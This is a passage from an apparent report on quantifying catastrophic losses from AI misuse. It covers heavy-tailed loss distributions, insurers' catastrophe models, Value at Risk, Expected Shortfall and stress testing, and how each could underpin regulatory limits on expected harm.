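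Corral also doubts that the record is complete. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, and he easily found ten missing Spanish ones with more than 10,000 deaths each. Cirillo and Taleb had checked their result by varying every death toll by up to 20% and by deleting up to seven epidemics at random, and α stayed below 1 throughout. Corral points out that deleting more epidemics cannot show how the missing ones would have changed the estimate.

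Corral's objection to the power law is convincing, but rejecting the power law does not make the average a reliable guide. In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, he calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that had already killed that many. The 18 recorded epidemics with at least a million deaths averaged about 21 million. The fitted log-normal, whose mean is finite, gave 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gave infinity. He presents this as a mathematical exercise and says the lesson is that such results may depend more on the model than on the data. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, concludes that nobody should base risk management for pandemics on the expected average without a real reason to treat the case as different. That advice applies even if the power law is wrong, because the log-normal is a credible alternative and its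 average is five times the recorded one.

### Data breaches and cyber losses

Records of computer crime are more plentiful. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts or leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008, measuring each by the number of people whose data were lost. For breaches affecting more than about 70,000 people, α was 0.7 ± 0.1, and they found no difference between businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. With an α of 0.7 and a steady rate of breaches, doubling the observation period multiplies the total number of people affected by about 2.7, because the largest breach is likely to be bigger over a longer period.

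An organisation cannot lose more records than it holds, so the size of a breach has a limit. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches grew somewhat faster than the organisations that suffered them. The limit is therefore likely to rise as data are concentrated in fewer and larger places.

Estimates of cyber losses in dollars are less settled than estimates in stolen records. According to *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 85% of recorded events cost less than $2 million, but the mean loss is about 160 times the median and higher than nine losses in ten. The study shows a log-normal fit to the losses and cites regressions in which losses from some kinds of event, at some kinds of company, may have an infinite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) models cybercrime complaints and deals with the milder case of a finite mean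 and an infinite variance. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) lists several studies, including work by Martin Eling and his co-authors, that found a good fit to cyber losses using extreme-value methods, which model only losses above a high cut-off.

Missing data may matter more than the choice of method. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) started with 132,126 cyber events from a leading commercial database. Only 3,792 of them, fewer than 3%, had both a recorded loss and the company details their model needed. Companies are reluctant to publicise attacks, and nobody knows whether the events with recorded losses are typical of the rest.

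| Data | Measure of size | Events | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 (Clauset and colleagues) | deaths | 9,101 | 1.38 |
| Epidemics since 429 BC (Cirillo and Taleb) | deaths | 72 | about 0.6 |
| The same epidemics (Corral) | deaths | 72 | 0.34 to above 1, depending on the cut-off |
| Data breaches, 2000–2008 (Maillart and Sornette) | people affected | 956 | 0.7 |

None of these figures measures AI misuse. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, derives a Pareto-like tail for losses from AI from the assumptions of a toy model, in which a system jumps to a dangerous state once some quantity passes a critical value. He notes the "dearth of empirical data on AI risk". An analyst who borrows an exponent from a neighbouring field can choose one above or below 1, and that choice determines whether an uncapped average exists.

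### When the spread itself is unknown

A distribution with a finite mean can still lead to an infinite expected loss if its spread is unknown. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a version of this in a 2009 paper on climate change and named it the dismal theorem.

In a log-normal distribution, for example, the mean equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. If σ is 2, the mean is about 7 times the median. If σ is 5, it is about 268,000 times the median. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that σ is 2 but allows a 1% chance that it is 5. The expected loss is then almost 2,700 times the median, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that σ is 5.

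With few observations, an analyst cannot exclude even larger values of σ. If the analyst starts with no particular view of the spread and learns about it only from limited data, the standard rules for updating beliefs give the logarithm of the loss a Student's t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has tails that fall only as a power. The loss itself then has an infinite mean for any finite number of observations. Weitzman's own version concerned welfare. He assumed that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as a catastrophe pushes people's consumption towards zero. Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for a little guaranteed consumption after the catastrophe.

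William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate policy, replied that this result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the harm from losing the last of one's consumption is unlimited. Otherwise, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can proceed. He also objected that, taken literally, the theorem would justify unlimited spending against any tiny chance of extinction, including from asteroid strikes, and people do not behave as if they believed that. Finally, he argued that societies learn, so the worst climate outcomes would occur only if governments watched the evidence build up for decades and did almost nothing.

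Weitzman, who did not insist that the expected loss was literally infinite, replied that once an analyst sets a limit to make it finite, the result depends on that limit, and there is little evidence for choosing one. He seems to be right about this, since the two caps raised the same problem. Nordhaus's point about learning is a good one for climate change but much weaker for an engineered pathogen, which might leave governments only weeks to respond.

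### Does it help that real losses are bounded?

An attack cannot destroy more wealth or kill more people than exist, so the average loss cannot be infinite. For exponents above 1, this limit on losses also removes much of the practical difficulty, because analysts can disagree about the worst conceivable loss without disagreeing much about the average. At α = 1.1, raising the cap on losses from a million times m to a hundred million times m increases the mean only from 8.5m to 9.4m. Analysts still need a good estimate of α.

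For exponents below 1, an upper bound on losses makes the average finite but not useful, because the average still depends heavily on the exponent. Take a plain Pareto law for epidemics that starts at 200,000 deaths and counts any toll above 7.7 billion as 7.7 billion. With Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of α, the mean is about 29 million deaths. Keeping the same undisputed bound but moving the estimate one standard error towards a lighter tail (α = 0.91) reduces the mean to just under 4 million, and moving it one standard error towards a heavier tail (α = 0.47) raises the mean to just over 100 million.

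A bound on losses is most helpful when somebody can enforce it. An insurer can write a maximum payout into each policy, so it knows the most it can lose on that policy. No contract limits how much people can lose in an attack.

A capped average can still settle some decisions. In the earlier example, caps of $1 trillion and $100 trillion both gave an average above the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use as their reference level for cyberattacks, so a regulator with that limit could refuse the activity without choosing between the caps. If the average exceeds a limit even with a deliberately low cap, the activity exceeds the limit. Developers who want to release a model need to show that it stays within the limit, and an average with a low cap cannot show this because the losses above the cap might account for most of the total.

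### Attackers who adapt

All of these fits assume that future losses will come from the same distribution as past ones, and some evidence supports this. The number of deadly terrorist attacks in Clauset and Woodard's data rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. Maillart and Sornette likewise found that the distribution of breach sizes stayed stable while the number of breaches rose sharply.

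Still, when people cause losses deliberately, a pattern's past stability is weak evidence that it will hold under new conditions. Attackers, unlike storms, look for the weakest point in a defence and try elsewhere once it is repaired. The records also contain only the attacks that past defences failed to prevent. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their probabilities therefore reflect past efforts at prevention.

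One explanation of the heavy tail in terrorism deaths suggests how quickly its shape could change. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed that the tail results from competition between attackers and states, which makes larger plots exponentially less likely to be carried out. The exponent depends only on how fast a plot's potential death toll grows with preparation and how fast states stop plots. Suppose attackers begin equal numbers of short and long plots, the potential death toll doubles with every month of preparation, and the police stop 62% of the remaining plots each month. The death tolls of the completed attacks then follow a power law with an α of about 1.38, which matches the estimate from the records.

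If an AI system let the attackers prepare twice as fast and nothing else changed, α would halve to 0.69. The expected death toll, which had been finite, would then depend on the cap. If the police used AI to stop more plots each month, α would rise. The contest is only one possible explanation, and nobody has measured either rate for AI-assisted plots. But if it is even roughly right, an exponent estimated accurately from decades of records could be badly wrong once AI changes those rates.

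## How catastrophe models estimate losses that have rarely or never happened

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate losses that are missing from their records. They construct hypothetical disasters from parts that can be studied separately and add up the damage each one would do, rather than fitting a curve to past totals. The method began with hurricanes and earthquakes, and insurers later extended it to terrorism and cyberattacks, where large events are few and attackers react to defences.

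### The parts of a catastrophe model

A standard model has four parts. The first is a list of simulated events, each with a yearly rate, which is the average number of times it happens per year. The second is exposure, the people, buildings and businesses that an event could hit. The third is their vulnerability, or how much of their value they lose when an event of a given strength hits. The fourth is the set of financial terms, such as deductibles and payout limits, that determine who bears the loss.

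A catastrophe model might simulate a hurricane that brings winds of 130 miles an hour to a town of 100,000 identical houses, each worth $300,000. If such winds destroy a fifth of each house's value, the damage is $60,000 per house and $6 billion for the town. If every house is insured with a $10,000 deductible, insurers pay $5 billion. Modellers repeat this calculation for thousands of simulated storms.

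A catastrophe model can estimate a hurricane's losses in a town that has never had such a storm, because each part of the calculation draws on plentiful evidence. Meteorologists have learned how hurricanes strengthen and weaken from hundreds of storms elsewhere, engineers have inspected houses after many of those storms, and insurers know where the houses they cover are. Whether the method suits another danger depends on how much evidence there is for each part of that calculation.

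### From a list of events to an exceedance curve

Real models contain tens of thousands of events, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Event | Loss | Yearly rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 0.1 | $0.1 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | 0.01 | $0.2 billion |
| 3 | $500 billion | 0.001 | $0.5 billion |

The average annual loss, which is the insurers' name for expected loss, is $0.8 billion. Event 3 supplies more than 60% of it.

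The same table gives the exceedance curve. If events happen independently and at steady rates, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r), where r is their combined rate. Events 2 and 3, which each cost at least $20 billion, have a combined rate of 0.011, so the chance of at least one loss that large in a year is 1.09%.

Insurers draw one curve for the largest single loss in a year and another for the year's total, because two events can happen in the same year.

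| Amount | Chance that the largest single loss reaches it | Chance that the year's total reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| $2 billion | 1.09% | 1.56% |
| $20 billion | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| $21 billion | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| $500 billion | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The curves differ at $2 billion because two $1 billion events in one year add up to that amount, though neither reaches it alone. Anyone setting a threshold has to specify which curve it limits.

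Insurers and their regulators often look at one point on the curve, the 1-in-200-year loss, which is the amount that losses have a 0.5% chance of reaching in any year. (It is a form of Value at Risk, which the next section covers.) Here it is $20 billion on either curve, and it would stay the same if event 3 were removed. It would also stay the same if event 3 caused a loss of $1 trillion instead of $500 billion, although the average annual loss would rise from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. An event of this size could even happen at almost five times the stated rate, and contribute nearly $2.5 billion a year to the average, without changing the 1-in-200-year loss.

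The estimated average loss can be wrong even when every number in the table is right, because modellers usually calculate it by simulating many years on a computer. In 10,000 simulated years, event 3 happens about ten times, give or take three, so chance alone typically moves the simulated average by about $160 million, a fifth of its true value. Simulating more years reduces this error but doesn't correct an error in the rate.

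### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, most insurers priced hurricane cover from averages of past claims. Those claims came from decades when few severe storms hit the most valuable coasts and far fewer people lived there. A small firm called AIR had been selling a hurricane model since the late 1980s, without much success. When Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida in August 1992, AIR told its clients within hours that insured losses might exceed $13 billion, far more than most of the industry thought a hurricane could cost. Insured losses came to about $15.5 billion, and eleven insurers failed. Within a few years catastrophe models were standard, and in 1995 Florida set up a commission to review the models insurers used.

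AIR made its estimate when the storm's path and strength were already known, so it was a good test of the exposure and vulnerability parts of the model. It did not test the model's hurricane rates, which can only be checked over time. In 2006, after two severe seasons, AIR's rival RMS raised its expected hurricane losses for Florida and the Gulf coast by about 40% for the next five years. No major hurricane struck the United States in those five years. Before that, one had struck about every two years, so insurers had some reason to think RMS's new hurricane rates were too high.

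There is no such check on event 3. Like activity B, it would probably not happen in fifty years even if its rate were ten times as high.

### Terrorists choose their targets

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, and within about a year AIR, RMS and a third firm, EQECAT, were offering terrorism models. These kept much of the structure of earlier catastrophe models, since engineers know what a bomb of a given size does to a building and employers know how many people work inside. But the historical record was no guide to how often attacks on that scale would happen, so the modellers replaced it with judgement. AIR used structured rounds of questions to have former intelligence and law-enforcement officials estimate how often attacks would occur and the likely weapons and targets. RMS combined expert judgement with game theory, the mathematics of choices that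 depend on what others do.

Models of deliberate attacks need game theory because attackers respond to protection. Suppose an attack on one building has a 50% chance of succeeding and would do $10 billion of damage, while an attack on another has a 40% chance and would do $8 billion. Attackers who want the most expected damage choose the first, where it is $5 billion per attempt. If guards halve the chance of success there, the attackers switch to the second building, and expected damage falls only to $3.2 billion. A model that treats attacks like storms would put it at $2.5 billion, because it assumes the attackers don't switch. The same reasoning applies to safeguards on one AI system when attackers can turn to another.

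Later losses provide little evidence about which modellers were right. In the twenty years after the September 2001 attacks, no attack in the United States came near their scale. The chance of that outcome was 67% if the true rate was 1 in 50 a year and 96% if it was 1 in 500, so two modellers whose estimates differed tenfold could both claim that events had confirmed them.

The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme gives insurers a written attack scenario and asks them how much they would lose. *Dark Speculation* quotes one in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta. Insurers had to estimate property damage, interrupted business and workers' injury claims. These estimates can show whether an insurer would survive the attack, but they can't be used to calculate an average loss because nobody has assigned the attack a probability.

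### Cyberattacks and shared software

Unlike a hurricane, which hits one stretch of coast, a software flaw can affect customers on every continent within hours. Cyber catastrophe models therefore record which firms use which cloud provider, operating system or security product, rather than where the firms are located. They simulate long cloud outages, self-spreading malware and corrupted software updates. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the chance that one cause produces losses on many policies at once.

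Modelers have few large cyber events from which to estimate how often such events occur and how much damage they do. The most destructive, the NotPetya malware of 2017, cost about $10 billion worldwide by a White House estimate. A study published that year by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, put the average economic loss from an extreme cloud failure at $53 billion, with a range of about $15 billion to $121 billion. When the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared commercial models in 2023, the highest estimate of the cyber insurance market's 1-in-200-year loss was about twice the lowest.

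Cyber losses remain uncertain even when the event is known, whereas knowing the event removed most of the uncertainty for Hurricane Andrew. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The cause, the date and the number of machines were soon public, yet the modelling firm CyberCube's estimate of insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. Since the range was almost fourfold for an accident that had just happened, a modeller's estimate for a deliberate attack that has never happened should have a much wider range.

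### The buyer's choice of model

Insurers choose which models to pay for, and lower loss estimates can save them money by justifying less capital and less reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. When RMS released a hurricane model in 2011 that sharply raised the estimates for many portfolios, some clients delayed adopting it or gave more weight to rival models. Reinsurers may have the opposite incentive, since they can charge more when estimates are high.

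Choosing the lowest of several loss estimates can bias the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose five modellers make independent estimates that are as likely to be too high as too low, and about two-thirds of such estimates fall within a factor of two of the true loss. A buyer who always picks the lowest of the five will typically get less than half the true figure.

An AI developer that must stay under a threshold and chooses its own assessor is in the same position as this buyer. Experts at a workshop on AI risk models said that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). A regulator could also require the developer to report every estimate it commissioned, which would remove most of the gain from shopping around.

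### Writing down events that nobody has seen

*Dark Speculation* proposes to supply the missing list of events for AI misuse by turning exercises like the Treasury's into a permanent process. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including its actors, decisions and turning points. A separate group of insurance underwriters reads the story and estimates the event's yearly rate and average loss. A coordinating agency multiplies the two to get the event's expected yearly loss, then adds this to the expected losses from other imagined events and from events that have already happened. The agency publishes the new total and commissions another story.

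The paper gives a formula for what an analyst misses without this process. Let λ be an imagined event's rate, ξ its average loss, and π the probability that the analyst would have considered it anyway. On average the analyst's expected loss is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For event 3 in the table, with π at 0.3, the shortfall is 0.7 × 0.001 × $500 billion, or $350 million a year.

This result depends on some generous assumptions. The average loss must be finite, which excludes the worst of the heavy tails in the last section. Catastrophes must arrive independently, but according to the paper, real attacks may cluster after somebody finds a new weakness. Clustering need not change the average, but it makes the bad years worse. The most doubtful assumption is that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, making the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. If the underwriters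 put the rate of event 3 at 0.01 instead of 0.001, an estimate that used to omit $500 million a year becomes $4.5 billion a year too high.

*Dark Speculation* considers exaggerated fears, which could lead a regulator to ban or delay a system for no good reason. It proposes keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can assign a very low rate to a frightening scenario. This is sensible, but the underwriters, like the writers, have no records to work from.

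A scenario that describes an attack on a particular street corner on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so its rate has to cover a range of similar attacks. Two scenarios may then include some of the same attacks, and adding their expected losses would count those attacks twice. Detail makes it easier to estimate the damage and see where someone could interrupt the attack, but it does not help much in estimating the rate.

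The proposal is a mathematical argument and reports no trial. The paper says the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it. Even a successful trial would leave out whatever the writers failed to imagine.

### Bands in place of exact numbers

Nuclear engineers also had few disasters to study. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they broke a core accident into sequences of smaller failures, gave each failure a probability, and combined the probabilities. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a workbook for AI systems.

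Assessors start from a description of the system, test results and expert judgement. They go through a catalogue of the system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they trace paths forwards from an ability to a harm and backwards from a harm to whatever would make it possible. For a simple path, they might multiply the probabilities that the ability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that harm follows.

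The assessors then place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, which run from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The summary shows the highest level found. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate.

Taking the maximum keeps a rare catastrophe visible. Adding activity B to Anterola and colleagues' cyber total raised it by only 1.5%, whereas in the workbook B would have its own entry. However, fifty scenarios at one level produce the same top score as a single scenario at that level. A second output partly makes up for this by counting the scenarios in each combination of bands.

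The likelihood bands are too wide for a limit on expected harm. Eight of them cover a trillionfold range, so a typical band spans a factor of about 30, and expected harm is uncertain by at least that much even before considering severity. The bands work better with limits that pair a likelihood with a severity, which Koessler and colleagues found to be more common for deaths.

Specialists from high-risk industries reviewed the method, and some asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. When the paper appeared, the workbook was an early version in its first user tests. Nobody had yet shown that separate teams would reach similar levels for the same system. Checking this would be a reasonable first test, and it could be done without a catastrophe occurring.

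### Tracing dependence on a few AI models

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* focuses on exposure and reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI agent deployments. If an insurer's 1,000 policyholders followed that pattern, and the three providers split the 80% equally, a defect in one provider's model could affect about 270 policyholders at once.

The study proposes that insurers and reinsurers record which policyholders depend on which AI models and pool their data on incidents. Reinsurers and modelling firms would combine these records with formal catastrophe scenarios to estimate the total loss that one cause could produce across many policies. The scenarios would include failures at a single supplier and failures that arise when many agents interact. The study also suggests that regulators commission such scenarios, which in the United States would be part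 of the Treasury's terrorism programme.

These are recommendations for models, so there are no estimates to test yet. They mainly concern agents that fail in ordinary business use. For misuse, the map of dependence would help most with attacks that hijack a widely used model, and much less when a criminal uses a model to attack firms that have never bought one.

Estimates depend heavily on which losses a modeller includes. In one scenario in the study, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. Counting that lost output could make the event's loss in the table tens of times as large. Anyone setting a limit on harm therefore has to specify whether it includes such indirect losses, and a modeller who includes them needs a model of the economy as well as of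 the attack.

### Where the data run out for AI misuse

The evidence for each part of a model is much thinner for AI misuse than for storms, and thinnest for biological attacks.

| | Hurricanes | Cyberattacks with AI | Biological attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events and rates | more than a century of storm records | many small attacks, few large ones | almost no sophisticated attacks |
| Exposure | addresses and rebuilding costs | partial records of who uses which software | good population data |
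| Vulnerability | engineering studies and past claims | depends on defences that change from month to month | depends on the pathogen and the response |
| Size of losses | insurance claims | sources disagree widely | epidemics as a rough guide |
| Check against outcomes | within years for common storms | possible for common attacks | none so far |

Jackson and colleagues explain why more incident reports alone will not fill these gaps. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, it also becomes harder to observe what they would achieve without it, and researchers need that baseline to estimate marginal risk. They may then have to rely on experiments in which volunteers attempt a task with or without a model.

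Such experiments measure how much a model multiplies the chance that an attack succeeds, but not how often anyone attempts one. Suppose a trial shows that a model raises attackers' chance of success by half, and that this carries over to event 3. At a baseline rate of 0.001, the marginal risk is $250 million a year. At 0.0001 it is $25 million, and at 0.01 it is $2.5 billion. A regulator with a limit of $1 billion would approve the model in the first two cases and refuse it in the third, even though the experimental result is the same in all three.

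Errors in estimating the steps of an attack also tend to be correlated. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it, so an expert who underrates the AI at one step is likely to underrate it at the next. Most current risk models treat the estimates as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the true chance of success at each is either 30% or 70%, with even odds. If the uncertainty at each step is independent, the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time on average. If the same unknown ability determines the chance of success at all five steps, the average is 8.5%. Modelling these correlations properly takes a lot of work, because five quantities have ten pairs to consider and ten quantities have forty-five.

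Some scenarios have not been modelled at all. Participants in the workshop thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. Like an average with a low cap, a lower bound can show that a system exceeds a limit but not that it stays within one.

Nobody can check a model's overall loss estimate against real catastrophes when few or none have happened, and waiting for enough of them would defeat the estimate's purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model instead, for example by comparing its assumption about novice hackers with the results of a controlled trial. This would put people who model AI misuse closer to the position of hurricane modellers after Hurricane Andrew, who had good evidence about the damage hurricanes cause but weaker evidence about how often they occur.

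They also recommend building several models on different assumptions. Two models may disagree about total losses and still rank the same safeguard first. That is enough to decide where to spend money, but applying a threshold requires knowing the total. If the models take the rate of the worst event from the same few experts, their agreement on that rate is weak evidence that it is right.

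## Measures that look at the worst cases instead of the average

Banks and insurers have to stay solvent even in their worst years, so they also use measures that summarise only the losses in those years. The two most common are Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall.

### Two measures of a bad year

Value at Risk (VaR) is an amount that losses have only a small, stated chance of exceeding. If L is the year's loss and p is a level such as 99%,

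VaR at level p = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − p

Activity A's 99% VaR is about $1.07 billion, because a year with more than about 1,074 frauds happens less than once a century. Activity B's is zero, because the trillion-dollar attack has a 0.1% chance each year and B causes no loss in the other 99.9% of years. The size of the attack doesn't affect the measure. A regulator who limited 99% VaR would therefore conclude that B was the safer activity.

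Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst years:

ES at level p = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_u du, from u = p to u = 1

In 100,000 years of activity B, the worst 1% are 1,000 years, of which about 100 contain a trillion-dollar attack and 900 contain no loss. The average loss across those 1,000 years, which is B's 99% ES, is $100 billion. Activity A's 99% ES is just under $1.09 billion, close to its VaR, because its worst years are only slightly worse than its other bad years.

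| Level | VaR of A | VaR of B | ES of A | ES of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1.07 billion | zero | $1.09 billion | $100 billion |
| 99.5% | $1.08 billion | zero | $1.09 billion | $200 billion |
| 99.95% | $1.11 billion | $1 trillion | $1.11 billion | $1 trillion |

Srivastava's shorter formula defines ES as the average of all losses at or above VaR. This works for smooth distributions but not for B, whose VaR is zero. Every year's loss is at or above zero, so the formula returns the ordinary average of $1 billion. A rule that limits ES should therefore define it as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases rather than by reference to VaR.

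A limit of $10 billion on 99% ES would allow A and refuse B, which no limit on the average can do. But if all of an activity's losses fall in the worst 1% of years, its 99% ES is exactly 100 times its average, so ES is no better than the average for distinguishing one rare catastrophe from another. A 1-in-200 chance of losing $200 billion and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 trillion both have the same average and ES as B. ES is also just as sensitive as the average to errors in the probability. An analyst who puts B's chance at 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 gets an ES of $5 billion, which is too low by a factor of 20, as is the average.

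### Four conditions for a sensible measure

In a 1999 paper, the mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four conditions that a measure of risk should meet. They called a measure that meets all of them "coherent". For a measure R applied to losses X and Y, the conditions are:

1. Monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
2. Translation invariance: adding a certain loss c adds exactly c to the risk, so R(X + c) = R(X) + c.
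3. Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number k multiplies the risk by k, so R(kX) = kR(X).
4. Subadditivity: combining two risks never produces more risk than the sum of the two, so R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y).

ES meets all four, while VaR can fail the fourth. Suppose two AI products each independently have a 0.8% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss. An insurer that covers one of them in full has a 99% VaR of zero, because 0.8% is less than 1%. If it covers half of each product, it has a 1.6% chance of losing at least $5 billion, and its VaR rises to $5 billion. VaR rises even though the average loss is unchanged and the insurer would lose $10 billion only if both products caused losses in the same year. ES falls from $8 billion to about $5 billion.

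Subadditivity matters to a regulator because a company may be able to split a risky product into smaller ones. A product with a 1.6% chance of a $10 billion loss has a VaR of $10 billion. If its developer could divide it into two products with a 0.8% chance each, both would have a VaR of zero, and the public would be no safer. Because ES is subadditive, splitting a product can't reduce the total ES of its parts below that of the original. Subadditivity also means that if a regulator allows each of ten developers an ES of $10 billion, and the estimates are right, their combined ES is at most $100 billion, however closely their risks are connected.

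Expected harm is also coherent, so these conditions count against VaR but not against using the average. The third condition is also open to doubt, because a loss ten times as large may be more than ten times as bad if it overwhelms the hospitals or insurers that would normally absorb it. In 2002, Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied proposed a broader class of measures that allows for this.

### Why banks changed measures and European insurers did not

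Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, sets an insurer's required capital at its 99.5% VaR over one year, so that insurers should survive all but the worst year in 200. On its own, a promise to pay for B's attack would add nothing to that requirement, because the attack is a 1-in-1,000 event. Swiss insurance rules use 99% ES instead.

Banks once set aside capital for trading losses according to their 99% VaR over ten days. One weakness of VaR is that it may show almost no risk when a trader earns a steady income by taking on a small chance of a ruinous loss. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, decided to replace this measure with 97.5% ES, and published the new standard in 2016. The change makes hardly any difference for losses that follow a bell curve, since 99% VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean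 and 97.5% ES lies 2.34 above it, but the two measures differ more when tails are heavy.

In the three-event catastrophe model from earlier, adding the $500 billion event leaves the 1-in-200-year loss at $20 billion but raises ES at the same 99.5% level from about $20 billion to about $116 billion.

### What Expected Shortfall cannot do

Under a Pareto law, ES is a fixed multiple of VaR when α is above 1:

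ES = α/(α − 1) × VaR

At an α of 3, ES is 1.5 times VaR. At 1.2 it is 6 times, and at 1.1 it is 11 times. An analyst who knew that VaR was $10 billion but did not know whether α was 1.1 or 1.2 would put ES between $60 billion and $110 billion. If α is 1 or below, ES is infinite unless losses are capped, in which case it depends on the cap, as the mean does.

Estimating ES usually takes more data than estimating the average, because a thousand years of records contain only ten from the worst 1%. Even for losses that follow a bell curve, estimating 99% ES to within a given number of dollars takes about 21 times as many years of records as estimating the average. For activity B, ES is the average multiplied by 100, so estimating either one to within a given percentage takes equally many years.

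Checking an estimate afterwards (backtesting) is also hard. A bank that reports 99% VaR for each day's trading should see losses exceed it on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year, and a supervisor can count these breaches. For ES, the size of the losses matters as well as their number. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring formula, applied to forecasts of ES alone, will always give the best expected score to the forecaster who reports the true value. Later work found formulas that score VaR and ES together, so backtesting is possible, but the Basel rules still check banks' models by counting VaR breaches. A supervisor checking a yearly catastrophe measure at 99% would see, on average, one breach per century.

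Using expected shortfall (ES) also requires choosing a probability level. B's ES is $20 billion at 95%, $100 billion at 99% and $1 trillion at 99.9%, so a regulator with a limit of $50 billion would approve B at 95% but refuse it at 99% or 99.9%. The level therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the dollar limit, because a company that may choose its own level can partly decide how strict the limit is.

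### Stressed loss

Stressed loss is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. It can be estimated even when nobody can defend a probability for the scenario. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested whether the country's 19 largest banks could survive a deep recession, whatever its exact probability. It found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total.

Srivastava's R-BED framework for evaluating AI systems in use separates stressed loss from expected loss and tail loss (VaR or ES). An evaluator may report a tail measure only if there is a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise, the evaluator must report stress scenarios instead of inventing a tail figure. Any system that could cause severe or irreversible harm needs at least one stress scenario, even if its expected loss is low. If nobody has assessed the scenario, the claim that the organisation could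 withstand it stays "unresolved", and the framework's rules do not permit full deployment.

Separating expected loss from stressed loss is useful because a safeguard can reduce expected loss and leave stressed loss unchanged. Suppose a developer's staff can review 500 suspicious accounts a day. They usually receive 300 and catch most misuse. If a criminal group opens 50,000 accounts at once, the staff can review only 1% of them that day, and the damage is almost as great as it would be with no review. Srivastava therefore wants stress scenarios to include the failure of the monitoring itself.

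Stress tests suit banks better than they suit AI misuse. A bank bears its own losses, so it makes sense to test whether it can withstand them. When somebody uses a model to attack a power grid or release a pathogen, most of the loss falls on people who have no connection with the developer. The developer might pass its own stress test even if hospitals were overwhelmed. A stress test for misuse would have to specify who must cope and with what, for example whether a region's hospitals could treat 20,000 patients in a month.

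Choosing the scenarios also involves probability. No company could pay for B's trillion-dollar attack, so if that scenario counts, B fails whether the attack's chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 billion. Without a limit on which scenarios count, the test would rule out almost any activity for which somebody can imagine a terrible enough outcome. Limiting the test to "plausible" scenarios prevents this, but calling a scenario plausible is a judgement about its likelihood without a number. Stressed loss is most useful for finding missing preparations, and much less useful for deciding whether a remote danger is acceptable.

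### The worst of several plausible distributions

Analysts who cannot settle on one loss distribution can calculate the average loss under each of several and use the highest. If experts put B's yearly chance of attack anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its expected loss lies between $100 million and $10 billion, and a cautious regulator would compare $10 billion with the limit. Unlike an average with a low cap, this method can show that an activity is within the limit, provided that the highest figure is below the limit and the true distribution is in the set.

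ES is a bound of this kind. Artzner and his colleagues showed that every coherent measure equals the highest average loss over some set of distributions. For 99% ES, the set includes every distribution in which no outcome is more than 100 times as likely as the analyst estimated. If B's attack is 100 times as likely as estimated, its chance rises to 10% and B's average loss rises to $100 billion, which is B's ES.

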